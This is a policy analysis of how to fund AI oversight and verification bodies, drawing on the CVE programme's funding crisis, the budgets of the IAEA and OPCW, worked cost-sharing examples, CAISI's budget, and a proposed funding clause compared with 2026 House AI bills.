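Some of the CVE programme's board members had worried for years about its dependence on one government. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that they announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over. Luxembourg's computer security centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The EU started its own database, and some companies reserved blocks of numbers in case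 the system stopped. These precautions were sensible, but they made it more likely that one flaw would get several numbers, which CVE exists to prevent.

The second deadline passed quietly after CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. The programme now seems to be a protected item in CISA's budget, according to Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. But even board members can't see the terms, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis*. In June 2026, members of Congress were preparing an amendment to write CISA's role into law, according to DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026).

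The programme's funding is now steadier, but it still comes from one payer. Its workload is growing, partly because AI finds flaws so quickly. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the programme had listed 67,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-September, and that it has been criticised as a single point of failure. A fixed contract could fall behind the growing workload even if nobody threatens to cancel it.

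Adding payers makes shortfalls more common but smaller, so a modest reserve can cover most of them. Suppose each payer has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. A body with one payer then has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget. With five equal payers that act independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 23%, but each departure removes only a fifth of the budget. If the body holds a fifth of a year's budget in reserve, it runs short only when two or more leave in the same year, which has a 2.3% chance. A reserve of two fifths cuts this to about 0.1%.

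This works only if the payers are unlikely to cut funding at the same time. Five AI developers might all cut their dues in the same market crash, and five governments might in the same recession, so a mixture of the two would be safer. Even with one payer, the CVE programme could have avoided most of the panic if the contract had required a year's notice and a reserve to cover that year.

### Assessed and voluntary contributions

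Governments that want to share a cost can ask for voluntary contributions or agree on compulsory ones, called assessed contributions. The United Nations calculates each member's share from its national income, averaged over several years. It gives discounts to countries with low incomes or heavy debts, and sets a minimum share of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% and China about 20%. Many other organisations adapt these shares to their own membership.

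Three bodies that deal with dangerous weapons show how much the results can vary. The figures are approximate.

| Body | Budget | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About €400 million a year in assessed money, more than a third of it for verification | Inspects nuclear sites |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About €80 million a year | Inspects chemical plants and checked the destruction of stockpiles |
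| Support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention | About $1.4 million in 2019, including the treaty's meetings | Organises meetings and collects countries' declarations, with three staff at the time and four later |

All three rely mainly on assessed contributions, so the method of collection can't explain why the biological weapons treaty's budget is so much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue of $3 million was about twice the treaty's 2019 budget. The treaty has no inspectors because its members never agreed to any. A formula for sharing costs is useful only once states have agreed on something worth funding.

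Compulsory contributions can still arrive late. Since the 1980s the United States has paid many of its dues, including those to the IAEA, months after the start of the year they cover. At both the IAEA and the OPCW, a state loses its vote only once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. In 2018 unpaid dues put the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention at risk, and the treaty's members responded by creating a reserve fund, which depends on voluntary contributions.

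Voluntary contributions are quicker to arrange than compulsory ones. When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, the IAEA estimated that the extra monitoring would cost €9.2 million a year, and it turned to voluntary contributions to begin the work. But donors can attach conditions, or stop paying when they dislike what the inspectors find. An AI agreement might start with voluntary contributions for the first year or two, as long as its text already set the date when compulsory contributions would begin and the formula for each member's share.

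### Dividing a verification budget among five states

Suppose five states agree to limit the most dangerous AI training and create an inspectorate that costs $100 million a year. The table compares three ways to split this cost. All the figures are invented, and the last three columns are in millions of dollars.

| State | National income | Share of large computing clusters | By income | By income, with a 40% cap | Mixed formula |
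|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $30 trillion | 60% | 50 | 40 | 57 |
| Q | $20 trillion | 25% | 33.3 | 40 | 27.5 |
| R | $5 trillion | 8% | 8.3 | 10 | 8.1 |
| S | $4 trillion | 5% | 6.7 | 8 | 5.5 |
| T | $1 trillion | 2% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.9 |

The mixed formula assumes that inspecting clusters costs $70 million and that headquarters and analysis cost $30 million. It allocates the first sum by clusters and the second by income. Like the airport method for developers, it charges more to those who create more work.

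A large state would have little financial reason to hide clusters, which matters because the system depends on honest declarations. If P, with an economy of $30 trillion, concealed a tenth of its clusters, it would save only about $1.8 million a year. It might well cheat to gain a military advantage, however.

Dependence on P is a bigger problem. Under the mixed formula, P could remove more than half the budget by refusing to pay, perhaps just after an unwelcome inspection. The cap limits this to 40%, but it makes Q pay as much as P, which is 50% richer. Q might accept that if it wanted an equal say, and both rivals may find equal shares easier to defend at home than shares set by an exact formula.

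Even with the cap, late payment can leave the inspectorate without money. It spends about $8.3 million a month. If the other four states pay their $60 million in January and P pays its $40 million at the end of September, the inspectorate will run out of money in August. It needs a reserve of at least $15 million to keep working until P pays. If P pays nothing and the agreement copies the two-year rule, P can owe nearly $80 million before it loses its vote. An AI inspectorate should probably suspend voting rights after one year and hold a reserve of at least $40 million.

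States outside the group would benefit too. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements could entrench inequalities between countries that build advanced AI and those that mostly use it. A token contribution, like the UN's minimum, would give poorer members a vote for very little money. Charging them more would raise almost nothing, since T pays at most $2 million under any of the formulas.

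### How international AI bodies get their money now

No international AI body has assessed contributions of its own. Britain has paid for the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which summarises the evidence on AI risks for governments. Its secretariat is in AISI. About 30 countries nominate experts to advise on the report, but they don't share the cost by formula. In effect, Britain values the report enough to pay for it alone, and the report could lose its funding and secretariat if a future British government wanted to save money.

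The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources, so the panel's staff have to compete with other UN work for funding. The UN has been cutting its budget because member states pay late.

In the network of national AI institutes, which began in November 2024, each government pays for its own institute and its own part of any joint test. This arrangement is easy to agree on, but it leaves nobody responsible for work that doesn't belong to any one institute. At the launch, governments and others announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the next administration dismantled.

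AISI's Alignment Project is the closest thing to a common fund. Its first round gave £27 million to 60 research projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the Canadian and Australian institutes also supported it. The project shows that governments and rival companies can contribute to a shared fund when someone offers to run it. Inspections will be harder to fund this way than research that all the contributors like, because each contributor would be paying to have itself inspected.

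Governments may also prefer to build their own defences. Britain's 2026 Budget included £70 million for a national centre on software vulnerabilities, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. That is more than the value of the CVE contract that nearly lapsed, although organisations around the world use the CVE list.

### Who should pay for chip-based verification

Large clusters are hard to hide because they need huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI already estimates the power capacity of the biggest ones, using mostly donated money. That kind of monitoring is cheap, but it can't show what a cluster is doing. To find that out, inspectors could visit, or the chips could produce signed records of where they are and what kind of work they have done.

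Different people would bear the costs of using chips in this way. The table assumes that makers sell 5 million AI chips a year at $40,000 each, and that the verification feature makes each chip 1% slower.

| Cost | Assumption | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and adding the feature | $40 per chip | $200 million |
| Lost performance | 1% of each chip's value | $2 billion |
| Inspectors and analysis | The five-state budget | $100 million |

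The feature adds 0.1% to the price of a chip, so chip makers could pay for it and pass on as much of the cost to buyers as the market allowed. They are also the only ones who can build it in cheaply. But a rule requiring the feature would have to cover every maker that sells to the participating states, or makers that left it out would have slightly cheaper and faster products.

Lost performance would cost $400 per chip, ten times as much as the feature itself, and owners would bear most of that cost. Spending another $100 million a year on better engineering would be worthwhile if it halved the slowdown, since owners would save $1 billion. States could fund this research jointly and give the design to all chip makers, because no maker would earn the full benefit of improving a feature that its customers don't want.

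States should pay for the inspectorate. If chip makers or cluster owners paid the inspectors directly, they would have the same influence over them as a developer has over an evaluator it hires. A state would also want proof that a rival's chips didn't contain a hidden way to falsify the records. Inspectors could buy 200 chips a year at random and take them apart. The chips alone would cost $8 million, which should come from the common budget so that the results belong to every member.

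Two treaty systems offer useful precedents for sharing the costs of on-site inspections. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency and the inspected state each bear their own expenses, but the agency repays unusual costs that arise from its specific requests if it agreed to beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states with stockpiles to pay for the inspectors who verified their destruction, unless the OPCW, which implements the convention, decided otherwise. This charged the states that had created the danger, but they often repaid the OPCW late, which contributed to its cash crisis around 2001.

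For AI, the IAEA's approach seems safer. Owners would pay for their own staff, record-keeping and lost computing time, and the inspectorate would never have to wait for money from a company or state it was inspecting. Chips already in use are an exception, because adding monitoring equipment to 200 existing clusters at $2 million each would cost $400 million, four times the annual inspection budget. Large companies can afford the equipment, but states may have to help universities and public laboratories pay for it.

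Inspections requested by another state need a separate funding rule. A state could demand one every month to slow down a rival or learn its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members consider charging a state that abuses its right to demand an inspection. An AI agreement could do the same and pay for all other requested inspections from the common budget, so that a poor country with a well-founded suspicion could afford to request one.

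## Writing the money into a law or agreement

A formula for sharing costs raises no money until it is written into a law or treaty, and even then the money may not arrive. The common warning that frameworks without financing rarely get implemented mixes up three different failures. A legislature may never adopt the framework, it may adopt one that nobody carries out, or officials may carry it out badly.

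A framework that provides no funding is often easier to adopt, because legislators don't have to cut anything else to pay for it. But leaving out the money can also make the framework less likely to work once it is adopted.

### What happened to earlier unfunded mandates

Some of the best systematic evidence comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. Since 2007 they have required each state to be able to detect, report and respond to dangerous outbreaks. States had until 2012 to build these core capacities and could ask for extensions, but the regulations created no fund to help them. By late 2014, 64 of 193 states reported that they had met the requirements, 81 had asked for more time, and 48 hadn't reported their status to the World Health Organization.

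Adoption was nearly universal. About a third of states complied fully, according to their own reports, and many of the rest did part of the work. Members didn't agree to add a financing mechanism until 2024. But money wouldn't have solved everything. The United States ranked first in a 2019 index of countries' readiness for epidemics and then had one of the highest death tolls from COVID-19.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that got its financing right, though its fund was only one reason for its success. In 1990 its members agreed to create the fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India, which had stayed out, soon joined. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members, and substitutes for the banned chemicals turned out to be fairly cheap. Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 82 studies of treaties in 2022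 and found that an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

Enforcement can even make up for missing money. In 1975 the US Congress required states to educate children with disabilities and set a goal of contributing 40% of the average cost per pupil. It has never paid half of that. Yet schools now serve more than seven million of these children, because parents can sue and school districts have their own tax revenue.

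Approved money can also go unspent. In the 1960s the federal government set aside $23 million to create about 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky found that three years later it had spent little of the money and created very few jobs, because so many officials had to agree on each step.

The warning therefore applies mainly to public bodies that have no income of their own and must hire people to do the work, such as the offices that supervise AI developers. It applies poorly to those who can afford to comply with a law and whom others can take to court, which describes most AI developers.

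### AI laws with and without money

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements took effect in January 2026, and developers pay most of the cost. The law would also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own. That part becomes operative only if a later budget funds it. The consortium's report is due by January 2027, but without an appropriation nobody is required to write it.

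Legislators passed both parts in a single vote, so general support for the law can't explain the difference. They may have cared less about the part that would cost the state more.

The EU AI Act is closer to the third failure. Member states had to name national authorities by August 2025, give them adequate money and staff, and report on those resources every two years. Many missed the deadline. The European Commission later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, citing member states' slow preparation and missing technical standards. Even a country that met the deadline could have named an authority with nobody who can examine a model.

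Europe's privacy law, which also requires governments to give their authorities the resources they need, suggests that enforcement may be underfunded but still happen. In 2021, three years after the law took effect, most of the authorities said they didn't have enough resources. Underfunding made enforcement slower and less consistent, but the authorities have still fined large technology companies hundreds of millions of euros.

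Company safety policies are a counterexample to the warning. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. Many did so without public money. But a policy costs little to write, and the companies have weakened some of the promises that would cost them most, such as Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally.

Funding without legal authority also has limits. Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, so the money has bought detection work. But AISI has no regulatory powers, so it can't order a developer to fix what it finds.

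### Why CAISI has so little money

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported, although the AI Action Plan had given it many more tasks. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's Republican chairman also wanted a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

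Transformer attributes the low figure to House rules, which keep a bill from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. Transformer reports that the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call's account conflicts with this, but in both accounts the committee never voted on a larger sum.

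The bill might even make CAISI slightly harder to fund. It would authorise $20 million, but the White House has requested more than that for fiscal 2027, and House rules generally let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorised amount. The House often waives such objections, but the bill would give opponents a new argument.

The missing money may instead be only a symptom of weak political support, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, according to a letter to appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, so CAISI received about half a percent of the budget of NIST, its parent agency. The organisations asked for more money but didn't name an amount.

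The administration could also act without Congress. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion main research account is flexible. Equipping CAISI would take about 11% of that flexible money. NIST would have to cut other research to free up the money, and so far its leaders haven't chosen to do that.

Other decisions had nothing to do with money, and a budget of $84 million wouldn't have prevented them. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days. In May the Department of Commerce took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

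But budgets also tend to stay near their previous level for reasons other than political support. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%. Congress agreed on $8.8 billion, only slightly less than the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The same tendency can keep a new programme at $10 million even when both parties praise it.

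Weak support probably explains why the administration hasn't moved money to CAISI, and the ceiling and inertia help explain why Congress hasn't provided more. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident could suddenly create a lot of interest in strengthening CAISI. Legislators would then have little time to work out a funding system, so it makes sense to draft one beforehand.

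### From a promise to a payment

Announced funding has to go through several steps before anyone can use it to pay a salary. The table uses American terms, but most countries have similar steps.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A law creates the programme and usually states how much Congress may give it | The stated amount is permission, not money |
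| Appropriation | A spending law provides the money, often for one year | Congress provides less, or provides it late |
| Collection | If fees pay for the work, officials write a fee rule and send bills | The rule takes a year or more, or companies challenge it |
| Spending authority | A law lets the office use the fees | The fees go to the Treasury, or Congress limits how much the office may use |
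| Hiring | The office recruits people and gives them security clearance | Pay limits and staffing caps keep posts empty |

If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of working on time, all five would have only about a one-in-three chance of working on time.

Congress authorises spending and provides the money in separate steps, which people often confuse. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act authorised about $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2026, twice what Congress eventually provided. Congress also spends more than $500 billion a year on programmes whose authorisations have expired. A bill that authorises $100 million for AI testing is therefore a good sign, but an office can't use it to hire staff until Congress provides the money.

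The step from collecting fees to spending them is easier to overlook. US agencies must normally hand their receipts to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep the money. Even a dedicated fund may have an annual spending limit, as does the Crime Victims Fund, which gets its money from fines and other penalties. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes $1.95 billion of the fund available for the year and expresses concern about the fund's health.

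That concern is also a reason not to fund AI oversight from penalties. Income from fines would fall when developers behaved well, but the office would still have to check on them. The office would also make money from finding violations, which would give developers a reason to distrust its reports.

An agency can have enough money and still be unable to hire the people it needs. The law that lets NIST recruit technical experts outside the ordinary federal system limits it to 15. In June, Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap for CAISI, but he withdrew that one too.

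Governments have to sign and ratify an international agreement, and each parliament then has to approve its country's contribution every year. The secretariat has to collect the money, which often arrives late, and hire inspectors from many countries.

### A usable funding clause

The clause below is for an office that costs $100 million a year and supervises six developers, as in the earlier example. The numbers are illustrative.

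1. Payer: every developer that the safety rules cover pays an annual fee, and the law counts related companies as one developer. Taxpayers cover whatever the caps in item 2 leave unpaid.
2. Charging base: developers' revenue determines how they split half of the budget, and their computing power determines how they split the rest. No developer pays more than 25% of the budget or 1% of its revenue. An annex to the law defines how to measure both.
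3. Collector: the tax authority bills developers a year in advance and puts the money in a separate account. The office can spend it without another vote, and developers have to pay while they appeal.
4. Start-up money: the same law appropriates $105 million, which the office can use until it runs out.
5. Reserve: fees include an extra $10 million a year until the account holds $50 million.
6. Adjustment: the budget rises with pay and with half of the growth in the number of major models. The legislature has to approve any increase above 20%.
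7. Protection from retaliation: fees don't depend on what the office finds, and the office can publish without a minister's approval. Any cut to its budget takes effect only after 12 months' notice.
8. Audit: the national audit office checks the accounts every year and reports on what the money achieved.
9. Review date: the legislature reviews the system after five years, but the fees continue unless it votes to change them.

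Under item 2, the largest developer in the earlier example would owe $37.5 million before the cap and $25 million after it. The others would pay $62.5 million between them, leaving $12.5 million for taxpayers. That public share gives the legislature a reason to review the budget each year without letting it deprive the office of the money it needs.

Start-up money has to last until the first fees arrive. If the fees take 18 months to arrive and the office runs at half its full size until then, it will spend $75 million on running costs. The high estimate for start-up costs adds $30 million.

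The adjustment rule raises the budget as the work grows. If pay rises by 4% and the number of major models goes from 12 to 15, a $100 million budget becomes $100 million × 1.04 × 1.125, or $117 million. The rule counts only half of the growth in models because some costs, such as secure rooms, barely depend on how many models there are.

Item 7 is the weakest, because a later legislature can repeal any of it. The notice period would still force a government that wanted to punish the office to do so openly, and would give staff and allies time to respond. The same items would work in an agreement between states. States would pay based on their national income and computing clusters, and the secretariat would collect the money.

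### What the Great American AI Act draft leaves out

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released their draft in June 2026. The draft is a useful test because it addresses funding more seriously than most AI bills. The table compares the clause with the text of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

| Item | In the draft | Missing |
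|---|---|---|
| Payer | CAISI's director may charge large developers and IVOs | A duty to charge them |
| Charging base | Fees may recover CAISI's costs but not exceed them | A formula for dividing the bill, and caps |
| Collector | CAISI, with a separate Treasury account that it can use without another vote | A deadline for the fee rule, and a duty to pay during appeals |
| Start-up money | Authorisation of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | An appropriation |
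| Reserve | Unspent money carries over | Permission to charge extra to build one |
| Adjustment | Nothing automatic | A link to pay and workload |
| Protection from retaliation | CAISI must publish summaries of audit findings | Notice of budget cuts, and a right to publish its own tests |
| Audit | The director reports the budget to Congress each year | An independent check of the accounts |
| Review date | CAISI's legal basis ends after three years | Fees that continue unless Congress changes them |

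The separate account is the draft's best feature, because it would protect fee money from yearly budget negotiations. The draft would also make hiring easier by removing the cap of 15 experts and allowing salaries up to the vice president's official pay, roughly $290,000, compared with the $195,200 in IFP's estimate.

The three-year limit could undo much of this. CAISI might not have a director for the first five months, and the director would then have to write a fee rule and consult the public on it. If the first fees arrived after 18 months, half the programme's life would be over. Few experts would leave a well-paid job for an office that might close so soon, and developers would have a reason to delay their payments.

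The draft also gives CAISI 27 duties, from licensing IVOs to developing tools for detecting AI-generated content. It doesn't rank them, so if Congress appropriated $20 million instead of $100 million, CAISI would have to choose which to neglect. A better draft would specify which duties start only when funding reaches a stated level.

The gaps have grown since June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the package into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. CAISI's $20 million is in one bill, and the rules for developers are in another, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The act would give most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations. The under secretary would also license IVOs, review incident reports and keep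 a register of developers.

The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register. Its sections on rulemaking, reporting and verification don't authorise any appropriations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no other funding. If both bills passed as written, the $20 million would go to CAISI, but much of the new work would go to a different office.

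Under the bill, the largest developers would pay for outside reviews by hiring their own IVOs. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, but the bill doesn't guarantee that a different IVO would do it.

The simplest repair would be to restore the draft's fee power, but give it to the under secretary instead of CAISI's director and make charging the fee mandatory. The FRONTIER Act already sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development, so officials would start with audited revenue and a second measure of size. However, they can only raise the thresholds for coverage, so they could remove companies from the list of payers, but adding smaller companies that turned out to be dangerous would require a new law.

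The penalty would also have to change. A developer that doesn't pay its registration fee faces a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is enough to enforce a small fee, but it would do little to deter a developer from withholding $23 million it owed for oversight.

There may still be time to add a proper clause. Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could pass the package before the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The same rivalry could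 hurt funding, since the committees that write AI rules don't control appropriations. Sponsors would do well to agree on the amount with the appropriators before reintroducing a bill.
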